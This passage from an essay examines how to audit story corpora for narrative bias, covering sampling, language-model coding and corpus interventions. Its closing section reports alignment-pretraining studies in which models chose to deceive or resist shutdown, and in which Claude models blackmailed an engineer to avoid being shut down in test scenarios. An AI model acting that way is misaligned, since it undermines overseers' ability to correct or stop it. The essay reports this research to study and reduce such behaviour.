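where 7.84 is a constant that depends on the chosen levels of certainty. Two groups of 137 stories take less than 70 hours to read closely, which is quite manageable. But in the invented corpus only 2% of stories have a homeless character, so a simple random sample would have to include nearly 7,000 stories to contain 137 of them.

### Choosing which texts to read

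Stratified sampling avoids this waste. The auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here the auditor draws 137 of the 200 stories with a homeless character and 137 of the rest.

The auditor must then weight each stratum's result by its share of the corpus. If 15% of the stories in a stratum show the pattern, and the stratum makes up 2% of the corpus, the pattern occurs in 0.3% of the corpus. Pooling the 274 stories without weighting would give an estimate of about 7.5%, which is 25 times too high.

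Someone also has to sort the stories into strata before anyone has read them. A search for "homeless" would put Dr Anand's story in the right stratum, but it would not find a character described only as sleeping in a doorway. The sample from the remaining stories may include some of the characters the search missed.

Auditors can also stratify by writer or source. In the first release of ROCStories, a random sample of 100 stories would contain about six by one prolific writer. Taking at most one story from each writer would better show how widespread a habit is among writers, but it would be a worse guide to what a model learns, because the model trains on everything the prolific writer produced.

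### What samples have revealed

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, show how much people can learn from a small stratified sample. They examined five public collections of multilingual web text used to train translation systems and language models. They treated each language in each collection as a separate corpus and drew about 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora. Fifty-one volunteers judged whether each line was language at all, whether it was in the right language and, if it came with a translation, whether the translation was correct.

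In 87 of the corpora, less than half of the text was usable, and in 15 the volunteers found no usable lines. Much of the supposed Hawaiian in one collection was Twi, a language of Ghana. Some "translations" had the right form but the wrong content. One paired an English sentence about Boris Johnson as the British prime minister with a Dutch sentence about Mark Rutte as the prime minister of the Netherlands. The volunteers found these problems by reading about 21,000 lines, between 0.00004% and 0.002% of the sentences in each collection.

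A simple random sample could easily have missed these problems. In mC4, one of the five collections, a randomly drawn sentence has a more than 63% chance of being in one of the eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect. mC4 is 93% correct if every sentence counts equally, but only 72% correct if every language does. Thousands of ordinary stories about other people could likewise make a story corpus look good on average and hide how it treats a small group.

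The percentages for individual languages are good enough to identify a corpus that is mostly rubbish, but too rough to rank two decent ones. A sample of 100 lines has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and only one person rated each line. Some raters did not know the language and worked from dictionaries and web searches. Kreutzer and colleagues compared such raters with proficient speakers in one collection, and the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a line was correct.

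The task was also easier than auditing stories. A reader notices a fault that affects half the lines almost immediately, and a native speaker could get through 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, though an unfamiliar language could take two hours. A harmful association may affect fewer than one story in a hundred, and the reader has to follow the plot to see it. The volunteers also flagged offensive lines, but in mC4 these averaged 0.06% across the languages, or about three of the 5,314 lines they read, which is too few to show which groups a corpus treats badly. The advice to look at 100 lines before using a dataset is therefore sound for finding broken text, but a clean result is not evidence that the stories are fair.

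Auditors can check the whole collection for some faults without sampling. They can find duplicated books, like those in BookCorpus, by comparing files, and skewed genres by counting labels. But someone still has to read a story to find out what happens to its characters, such as a housemaid in a romance.

### The cost to the people who read

Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators, including creators of LAION and the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Several recommended inspecting data by hand. One team had found black bars across some satellite images this way. But some creators admitted that they had not curated their own datasets properly because it took so much human labour. One said that the field broadly undervalues work on data. Another thought that listing a dataset's flaws in a paper made rejection more likely, because reviewers would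 copy the list into their reviews.

Orr and Crawford approached 47 people, and those who agreed to talk may well have been the more conscientious ones. If so, neglect is probably more common in the field than among the people they interviewed.

Pay affects what kind of reading a project gets. DeLucia and colleagues' ratings of machine-written stories cost about 24 cents each. At that price, rating every story in ROCStories once would cost less than $24,000. At $15 an hour, 24 cents pays for about a minute of reading, which may be enough to judge fluency but is hardly enough to work out whom a story presents as at fault. Spending fifteen minutes on each story would cost about $370,000 at that wage, and trained literary readers might reasonably expect more.

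The work can also be distressing. Keyes and Austin (2022), in *Feeling fixes*, audited a face recognition dataset of more than a million images of 38 transgender people, and kept journals of how it felt. Researchers had taken the images from YouTube videos that the people had posted to share their experience of hormone treatment with others like them. The dataset's main creator told journalists that distribution had stopped in 2014, but Keyes and Austin found that other researchers were still receiving access as late as 2017. They also found that in April 2021 anyone with the link could open the video files without a password.

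Both auditors are trans. They described the experience as largely unpleasant, and felt rage, horror and helplessness. To trace the people in the dataset they had to open the videos, which played automatically, and one auditor began making painful comparisons with the people on screen. There were better moments, such as finding a trans researcher who had obtained the dataset and then declined to use it. The anger was useful because it drove them to examine the records more closely. They criticise existing audit frameworks for including little or nothing about emotion, and expect that auditors inside technology companies would feel pressure to suppress it.

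This is the experience of two people with one unusually upsetting dataset. Someone reading ROCStories, where people lose phones and play basketball, will probably be more bored than upset. But the case shows a problem with the sensible advice to include readers from the groups that a corpus depicts. Those readers are more likely to recognise a demeaning story, but also more likely to be hurt by it. A project that relies on them has to allow for this in its schedule. If readers can manage only four hours a day of such material instead of eight, the reading will take twice as many days.

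### Smaller corpora and vetted sources

Bender and colleagues advise collecting no more data than one can afford to document. The effect of this rule depends on what counts as documenting. If it means reading, ten people could approve 300 million words in a year. That is ample for fine-tuning a story generator, but it is only about 1/37,500 of an 11-trillion-word corpus, and no developer of a general model would voluntarily accept such a limit.

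The rule is more workable if curators document sources instead of individual texts. Van Oort and colleagues did this for GPT-NL, a language model that the Dutch government funds. Their public corpus has 21 Dutch collections with 36 billion tokens in all. By the same rule of thumb as for English, reading these would take one person about 900 years, but the curators had only 21 collections to assess. They proceeded roughly as follows:

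1. They gathered information about each collection, for instance by talking to the people who had made it.
2. They ran a sample through software that scored each text for language and for signs of poor quality, such as repeated lines. People then read examples from different score ranges, especially texts that the filters would only just keep or remove.
3. They adjusted the filters for that collection, applied them to all of it, and removed personal data, harmful language and duplicates.
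4. They assessed the remaining risks, and either rejected the collection or approved it with a risk level. When training the model, they generally planned to repeat high-risk collections less often than low-risk ones.

The second step is a form of stratified sampling, and it uses readers efficiently by sending them to the texts where a filter is most likely to be wrong. For example, the language filter can give dialects lower scores for Dutch than the standard language, so an unadjusted threshold would remove some dialect speakers' writing. The fourth step gives curators an alternative to keeping or deleting a whole source.

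Still, vetting sources this way would do less for a story corpus than it does for GPT-NL. Municipal council documents make up almost 40% of GPT-NL's Dutch text, and much of the rest comes from courts, parliament and government. These documents contain relatively little narrative, so the project avoids much of the problem of narrative bias. A curator of fiction could vet publishers or websites, but a source that is polite and free of slurs may still publish many stories that portray builders as lazy.

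The project's copyright rules also favor old texts. Collections of English public-domain texts supply 132 billion of the corpus's 207 billion English tokens, and books and newspapers are often in the public domain because they are old. A Victorian novel meets the copyright rules because of its age, but including it also adds its attitudes to housemaids to the corpus. This is an example of the value-lock that Bender and colleagues feared. Van Oort and colleagues knowingly accepted a similar problem when they kept Dutch archives with a lot of harmful content, because these also contain much of the country's history. They advise others to inspect these archives before using them. Their paper documents how they chose the data but does not test whether the choices make a model's writing fairer.

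### Who is allowed to read

All of these methods require access to the texts, which outsiders often don't have. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documentation for 41 releases from 17 families of language models against 24 requirements about pretraining. The requirements came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. The average release met 8.9 of the 24.

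None of the 41 releases met the requirement for outside access to the data. Only three adequately described what kinds of text the corpus contained, while 37 adequately documented its size. An outsider can therefore often estimate how many thousands of years it would take to read the corpus, but not how much of it is fiction.

Newer models do not reliably come with better documentation. Islam and Zaman compared consecutive releases in the same model family in 24 cases. The documentation score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. For the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and gave the proportion of training text from each. The documentation for later Llama models describes the data only in broader terms.

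The study covers only models whose developers released at least the trained model, so it can't show how developers of fully closed models would score. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the two researchers then checked them. The second researcher worked from records the first had already reviewed, so they could not calculate how often two independent readers would have agreed. The requirements are also strict, so a developer that gave partial information can still score zero.

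Islam and Zaman judged that all 14 of the releases they classed as open source provided enough for others to reproduce the data, a far better result than for the other 27. These 14 are therefore a good place to start for someone who wants to read a sample of a model's training data. The findings may not apply to a closed model, because its developer may have chosen different sources or filtered them differently.

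A summary of a corpus is useful even if auditors can't access the texts. They could use a list of sources to choose which public websites to sample, and the share of fiction to decide how much to read. But a summary, whether voluntary or required by law, doesn't let anyone read the texts themselves, so auditors couldn't find Dr Anand's story just from knowing that 4% of a corpus is fiction.

Copyright is one obstacle to going further, since a developer with permission to train on a text may not have permission to republish it. This limits even GPT-NL, whose makers will release only descriptions of the roughly 25 billion Dutch training tokens that news publishers and other partners licensed to the project.

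Some web corpora are public. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) presents one that its makers call the largest multilingual resource of its type. For the next version, they planned to release all the documents from before filtering, close to 500 terabytes compressed. Few people could store that much text, but an auditor needs only a few thousand randomly chosen documents, and could draw them from those the filters removed as well as those they kept.

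## Can language models do the reading instead?

A language model can already read far more fiction than any team of people. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used one to answer 304 questions about each of 61,608 short stories, for about $1,600. Those stories contain about 290 million words, which would take one person nearly ten years just to read. At the same rate, asking those questions about a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost roughly $60 million, while human readers would cost billions.

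How far an auditor can trust a language model's answers depends partly on how much of the work the model does. The model can apply codes that people wrote or propose its own. Researchers can also train a new model on the corpus and examine what it learned.

### Applying a codebook that people wrote

A codebook defines each code and gives examples and borderline cases. Applying one with a model takes roughly five steps:

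1. Readers closely read a sample of stories and write the codebook.
2. They turn each code into a question with fixed answers, such as "Does a homeless character take someone's property?", and ask the model to quote the passage that supports its answer.
3. The model answers for stories that readers have already coded. The readers examine the disagreements and reword unclear questions.
4. They test the new wording on other coded stories, because it may fit the first set by accident.
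5. They run the model on the rest of the corpus and check samples of the results.

A model is more likely than a keyword search to catch the theft in Dr Anand's story, because it can use the sentence "On Friday the silver was gone, and so was he."

How the questions are put to the model matters a great deal. When Russell and colleagues asked all their questions at once, the model answered only 68% of them, compared with 95% when they asked about one aspect of the narrative at a time, such as plot or setting. An auditor who treated missing answers as "no" would have underestimated how common many patterns were.

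### Letting the model propose the codes

A codebook covers only what its writers noticed. Concept induction tools such as LLooM try to address this by having a model summarise texts, group similar summaries and propose a concept for each group, with a written test for deciding which texts fit it.

Russell and colleagues got their 304 questions in a similar way, starting with human and machine-written stories based on the same premises. GPT-5.1 converted 600 of these stories into structured summaries of elements including characters, events and setting. It then compared the versions of each premise and proposed features that distinguished them. Three rounds produced 408 candidates, and merging near-duplicates left 304.

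The features a model proposes depend on the text it is given and the purpose they serve. When GPT-5.1 compared full texts instead of summaries, only six of the 20 most useful features were the same, and the new ones were mostly about style, such as humour and vocabulary. All these features were meant to distinguish human from machine writing, so they may not reveal contempt for builders.

*AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes DataEvolve, a system that uses language models to clean pretraining data. One model reads 100 sampled documents and logs their problems. Another writes cleaning instructions, and a third applies them to 500 documents. A fourth scores 50 of the results from 1 to 10 and adds any new problems to the log. The best instructions so far become the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds for each of eight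 categories of academic web text, the system cut 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged about four points higher across 18 tests than one trained on the raw text.

The log would be useful in an audit because nobody has to list the problems in advance. But the problems Mi and colleagues describe are mostly faults such as broken equations and corrupted symbols, which a well-formatted story about a lazy builder would not contain. An auditor could ask the models to log demeaning portrayals instead. Even then, a log of faults in single documents would not show patterns that appear only across many stories, such as the shortage of middle-aged protagonists that Sojib and colleagues found by counting.

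### Looking inside a model trained on the corpus

A model's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers, which are hard to interpret because a single number can respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to convert this list into a much longer one with only a few active entries, and to reconstruct the original list from those. Ideally, each entry in the longer list, called a feature, responds to one recognisable idea.

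Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, used sparse autoencoders to study a corpus of 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës:

1. They trained a small GPT-style model on the novels, which have about 7.6 million tokens.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's eight layers. It converted 896 numbers into between 2,688 and 4,480 features, of which only 50 could be active at once.
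3. They ran 665 short phrases through the model, having labelled each with one or more of 11 concepts, such as marriage, wealth and duty.
4. They recorded which features responded more often when a concept was present, and linked two concepts when the same feature responded to both.

Gender, family and marriage formed a connected group throughout the model. In the last layer, marriage was also strongly linked to wealth and society, but only weakly to love. The clearest features were for men, while features for women usually responded to other concepts as well. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits what literary scholars say about the novels.

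Some of the links may come from the test phrases instead of the novels. The phrase "his wife" is labelled for marriage, women and men, so a feature that merely recognises the word "wife" would appear to connect all three. There is also no comparison corpus. Roland and So's pair of BERT models, one trained with novels and one without, is better in this respect because comparing them can show what the novels added.

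Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that the choice of concepts also limits the results. Class hardly showed up, although they had chosen these authors partly for their interest in class. They suspect that short phrases capture it badly. So if no feature reveals an association, an auditor can't conclude that the corpus lacks it. When a feature does reveal one, somebody still has to find and read the passages responsible.

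### How well models code stories and interviews

Russell and colleagues had two people answer 240 of the questions, spread over 12 stories. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with them at an average kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.74 between the two people.

A later check was much less favourable. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) recoded 14 of the features in 400 of the machine-written stories without seeing the original answers. The two sets of answers can be compared feature by feature for 200 of those stories.

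| Feature | Exact agreement with StoryScope |
|---|---|
| Whether the narrator uses "I", "you" or "she" | 85.5% |
| Whether there is one clear climax | 79.5% |
| Whether institutions act as characters | 59.0% |
| How openly the story explains causes | 29.0% |
| Whether the protagonist takes the initiative or reacts | 28.5% |
| Which types of relationship appear | 2.5% |

The last figure is a strict measure, since it requires two complete lists of relationships to match. Many other disagreements were between neighbouring answers, such as "mostly initiates" and "mixed". This check also had only one coder, who worked from labels that an AI had drafted, so it can't show which set of answers is better. But agreement was low on who acts and why things happen, which is the information an audit of narrative bias needs. The choice of answers also affected a result built on the features. Sedaghat Payam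 measured how much more alike different models' stories are when they share a prompt, and the new answers halved the estimate across all 400 stories, from 0.38 to 0.19.

Models do better when a code names something concrete. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, a 2026 paper on an analysis tool, a model applied three codes from an existing codebook (documentation, ethics review boards and consent) to 23 interviews with researchers and data curators. Its count of mentions matched the human count in 83–87% of the interviews and was never off by more than one, though matching counts don't guarantee that it picked the same passages. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) similarly found that models were more reliable on easy sentences, which people tended to overcomplicate, while people did better on difficult ones.

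### People are not a perfect standard

These comparisons mostly treat a model's disagreement with people as error. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five models applied a 72-code codebook to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. For each message, the researchers divided the number of codes two coders shared by the number either had used. Pairs of people averaged 0.52, and person-model pairs averaged 0.30.

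An education expert compared pairs of codings, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When the expert preferred one, it was the person's in 265 cases and the model's in 250, a difference well within chance, although the models had done worse by the usual reasoning.

Results varied widely between models and between codes. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human coders in 59% of its decided comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. Models did badly on codes that required them to infer an unstated purpose. For example, the expert approved the code for giving pupils different levels of support 86% of the time when only a person had applied it, but 27% when only a model had. The pattern reversed for a code about inquiry and deep questions, with approval at 23% for people and 65% for models. The human coders all seem to have used that code too rarely.

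The study had only one expert, and its figures for individual codes rest on few cases. It also used teachers' messages rather than stories. Still, it is a good reason to decide what a model should do for each code separately. An auditor might let a model record which character loses property but leave irony to human readers.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to treat human labels as the truth. Experts described dataset papers using DataRubrics, a set of criteria for documentation and quality, and a second expert checked each description. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the labels with the help of a model's answers, they found that 26% were wrong despite the second check. A second expert's approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, even on questions with fairly factual answers. The 26% isn't a general rate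 of human error, because the model may have steered the researchers towards some errors and away from others.

### The dispute over machine thematic analysis

Many qualitative researchers object to using language models for this kind of reading at all. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is a statement by 419 researchers from 32 countries, including Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis. They argue that reflexive methods need a subjective researcher who reflects on their own position, which a model can't be. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, which Glessmer (2026) summarises as including harm to the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies.

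Several replies accept some of these concerns but reject a ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that a ban could stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative research. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, proposes distinguishing analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, note that generative AI is not a single method, and that researchers can configure many open models for their own purposes.

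Jowsey led a test that gave Microsoft's Copilot whole sets of interviews and one long prompt asking for every phase of thematic analysis. For one study, of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them, Copilot produced no themes about practitioners and made up seven of its eight quotations. In response, De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, gave GPT-4o the interviews from that study one at a time, merged duplicate codes and only then asked for themes. GPT-4o produced eight themes for parents and six for practitioners, and at least 20 of the quotations it selected also appear in the original researchers' paper.

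The experiment shows that Copilot's failure was not inevitable, but it used a different system as well as a different procedure, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure. De Paoli also judged the match with the human themes personally, largely from their labels, and one sub-theme appears under two themes.

Even if the signatories are right about interpretation, a model could count how often a pattern occurs once readers have defined it. Their objections about labour and the environment also apply to counting, and grow stronger as the corpus gets larger.

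### Can a biased model find bias?

An obvious worry is circularity. A model that learned from stories about thieving maids may find them unremarkable, and so fail to report them.

A model can represent a stereotype and still recognise it, so this problem is less damaging than it first appears. Knowing that writers often portray maids as thieves may even help the model spot another example. The worry is more serious when the question is open. "Who took the silver?" leaves little room for prejudice, but "What is wrong with this story?" requires the model to judge what is normal, and it could easily accept "despite her age" as a compliment.

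A model may also make more mistakes about some groups than others. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that models coding interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh made errors that varied with the interviewees' characteristics. Those models are now old, but the guardrail models that flagged marginalised groups too often in the 2026 audit had a similar fault.

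Such errors can create an association that isn't in the data. Suppose homeless and housed characters both steal in 10% of their stories, and a model detects 90% of the thefts by either group. It wrongly reports a theft in 8% of the stories where a homeless character is innocent, but in only 2% of those where a housed character is. The reported rates would be

homeless characters: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%

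housed characters: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

The audit would then report that homeless characters steal 1.5 times as often, when the real rates are equal.

Auditors can test whether a character's group affects a model's reading by changing only the group. They could turn the homeless man in Dr Anand's story into a visiting cousin, ask the model again whether he took the silver, and repeat this for a few hundred stories. If the answers change systematically, the model is responding to the group. Asking several models is a weaker check because their answers tend to be similar. The five models that Liu and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with people, and when all five chose a code, the human coders had chosen it only 63% of the time.

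Circularity is a reason to have people check the model's work separately for each group, but not to prefer people for everything, because human readers have blind spots too.

### Dividing the work

The following example, with invented numbers, combines human and machine reading for a corpus of 100,000 stories.

Readers first code 500 randomly chosen stories. They notice that homeless characters often threaten somebody's property, and write a definition of the pattern. The definition fits 20 of the 500 stories (4%), which is compatible with a true prevalence of about 2.6% to 6.1%.

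A model then applies the definition to all 100,000 stories and flags 8,000. Readers check a random 500 of the flagged stories and a random 1,000 of the 92,000 unflagged ones, mixed together so that they don't know which are which. The pattern is really present in 225 of the flagged stories (45%) and 10 of the unflagged ones (1%). The corrected estimate is

8,000 × 0.45 + 92,000 × 0.01 = 3,600 + 920 = 4,520 stories, or 4.5%

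The uncorrected figure of 8% was almost twice as high. The model found about 80% of the real cases and wrongly flagged only 4.6% of the other stories. But because the pattern is rare, this still produced 4,400 wrong flags, more than the 3,600 correct ones.

The same 8,000 flags could mean very different things, depending on what the readers find:

| Flagged stories that fit | Unflagged stories that fit | Corrected prevalence |
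|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| 45% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 45% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

In the third row, the corrected prevalence is close to the model's 8% only because the number of harmless stories the model flags nearly equals the number of harmful ones it misses. A curator who deleted the flagged stories would remove 4,400 harmless ones and leave 4,600 harmful ones in the corpus.

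With the original results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.9% to 5.2%. Without the model, readers would need to check a random sample of about 3,700 stories, instead of 1,500, to be as precise. At 15 minutes a story, the model saves them about 550 hours.

The correction holds only for this corpus, model and definition. If the auditor adds stories from another source, the model's error rates may change, so readers need to check a new sample. To compare homeless with housed characters, they also need to check each group separately, because an average error rate would hide the kind of false association calculated above.

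The 10 cases the model missed are worth rereading more closely. If several resemble Dr Anand's story, where nobody mentions a theft, the readers can add an example of this kind to the definition. At StoryScope's cost per story, rerunning the model on all 100,000 stories would cost about $2,600.

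## Do biased stories in the data lead to biased stories from the model?

A developer who knows that 4,520 stories in a corpus portray homeless people as a threat to property still doesn't know what a model trained on that corpus will write. The best way to find out is to train one model on the original corpus and another on a version changed in only one way, then compare the models. Few researchers have done this, because pretraining is expensive, and those who have mostly measured something other than stories.

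### Changing the corpus

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used small models to reduce the computing time such experiments need. Their corpus came from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. The corpus includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Like BERT, the models fill in hidden words. A training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

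Male terms were twice as common as female ones in this corpus. For every sentence with a gendered term, the researchers added a copy with the gender flipped, such as "he cooked dinner" for "she cooked dinner". This made the corpus 59% larger, and the resulting model was clearly less biased on two standard tests. The result held across four runs with different random starting points. As a control, they instead added the same number of randomly chosen duplicates, which reduced bias only slightly. Most of the reduction therefore came from balancing the genders rather than from repeating sentences.

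They then removed the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. This reduced the model's bias significantly and made it slightly worse at language. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced its language ability by the same amount but reduced bias less. This control is important because a model can score as less biased just by being worse at English. Across nine BabyLM models, the correlation between language ability and bias was 0.83.

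The researchers also had a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them. Bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting added Llama's own style and biases to the corpus. The same could happen to a story collection cleaned this way. Software that randomly swapped references to race and gender throughout the corpus worked better. It reduced bias more than adding gender-flipped sentences did, and slightly improved the model's language.

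These experiments are well controlled and support the basic assumption behind auditing data. But changing single sentences can leave a story's prejudice intact. If we flipped the genders in Dr Anand's story, a homeless woman would steal from a male doctor. The corpus would then contain two stories in which a homeless person is a thief.

### What the bias tests measure

Trhlik and colleagues averaged the scores from two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The items in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) are pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. An invented example would be "The maid stole the spoons" and "The banker stole the spoons". The score is

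100 × pairs in which the model favours the stereotype ÷ all pairs

and 50 counts as unbiased. StereoSet is scored in much the same way.

Both tests have known faults, and *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) catalogues pitfalls in fairness benchmarks. Some items don't test what they should. *CrowS-Pairs* reports that online workers who checked samples from both datasets approved 80% of its own items but only 62% of StereoSet's. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs are also mainly American. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the score, so a model that always favoured the stereotype about women and never the one about old people could get the ideal score of 50.

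Such scores may not predict what a model does in a story, which is a more serious problem for our purposes. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested models on realistic tasks, including writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation. According to *Once Upon a Bias*, the standard scores did not correlate significantly with the bias in these longer texts. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned a multiple-choice bias test into story openings for models to continue, and the two versions of the test gave inconsistent results.

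The BabyLM experiments show that changing a corpus can change the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. They don't show that the model would tell fairer stories, and these models can't write stories well enough for anyone to check. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

### Bad data that makes a model easier to correct

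Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that, once post-training is taken into account, removing toxic text from the training data is a mistake, even if that text makes the model more biased at first.

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

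| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The first row agrees with the BabyLM result, since bad data made the uncorrected model worse. In every other row, the model trained on 4chan did better. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions of ordinary text worsened less. Beyond 10% 4chan data, the advantage under steering began to shrink.

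The proposed mechanism concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

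Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in filtered text, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity will damage those concepts too. More examples of toxicity reduce this overlap. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the internal numbers of the Olmo models detected toxic text slightly more accurately for the model trained on 4chan.

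Li and colleagues leave testing this on anything besides toxicity to future work. There are three reasons to doubt that it extends to narrative bias. First, steering requires labelled examples, and they had thousands of statements that people had marked as toxic or harmless. To steer a model away from contempt for builders, someone would first have to find and label stories that show it, which is itself an audit. Second, the mechanism applies to concepts that are rare in the data, and thieving maids may already be common in fiction. Third, a developer can aim for no toxicity at all, but the harm in a stereotype lies in its proportions, so the aim would be for some maids in stories to steal, but not far more often than bankers.

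The argument still counts against deleting every biased story. A model that has never read about contempt for builders may be worse at recognising it. Halperin and Lukin suggested marking problematic stories instead of removing them, and Li and colleagues tested a similar method, labelling each training text as toxic or non-toxic. When they prompted the model with the non-toxic label, its score on the test in the table fell from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second set of prompts it fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. Marking is therefore promising but unreliable, at least for toxicity.

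### Stories about AI

Some of the best evidence on how depictions affect a model comes from text about AI. Much of that text, especially science fiction, portrays AI systems as treacherous, and models trained on it later play the role of an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether these portrayals affect how models behave in that role.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. Two more learned from unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. All the models received the same post-training. Each test question described a dilemma and offered two actions, one of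 them "misaligned", such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last row is an additional model that saw the documents about bad behaviour only at the end of pretraining.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
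| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 46% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It lowered the rate by 36 points before post-training and by 22 points afterwards, so about three fifths of the effect remained.

The results for the bad examples are harder to interpret. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, the model was better behaved after post-training than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct. When they added the examples at the end, the model stayed worse. If the same is true of stories, a prejudiced collection would do more harm in fine-tuning, which comes last, than in the middle of pretraining.

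The test has limits. Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight overall preference before post-training. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each model. They also wrote the synthetic documents to match many of the test's scenarios, although the good examples worked about as well on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents.

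The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. In a separate experiment, the researchers used only stories, including public-domain novels they had rewritten to add a friendly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories improved behaviour much less than the targeted documents, possibly because most of the words in a novel describe scenery, plot and other characters. Another possible reason is that the targeted documents resembled the test.

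Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success with stories in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional test scenarios, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that a model treated such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

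To counter this, they had a model write stories about an AI that acts on Anthropic's principles, none of them specifically about blackmail. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the transcripts alone. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred behaviour.

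Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. Many of the stories narrate a character's reasons and emotions, but the researchers think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. Their experiment shows only that good stories help, not that science fiction caused the bad behaviour, since good stories could help whatever the cause.

Both teams changed how a model predicts one type of character will act, and "the AI betrays its makers" is a casting pattern much like "the maid steals". The comparison isn't perfect, because a chatbot plays the AI itself but only describes the maid. Still, if a small amount of text can change how a model plays a character, it would be surprising if stories about maids had no influence on how it writes one.

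### What models write

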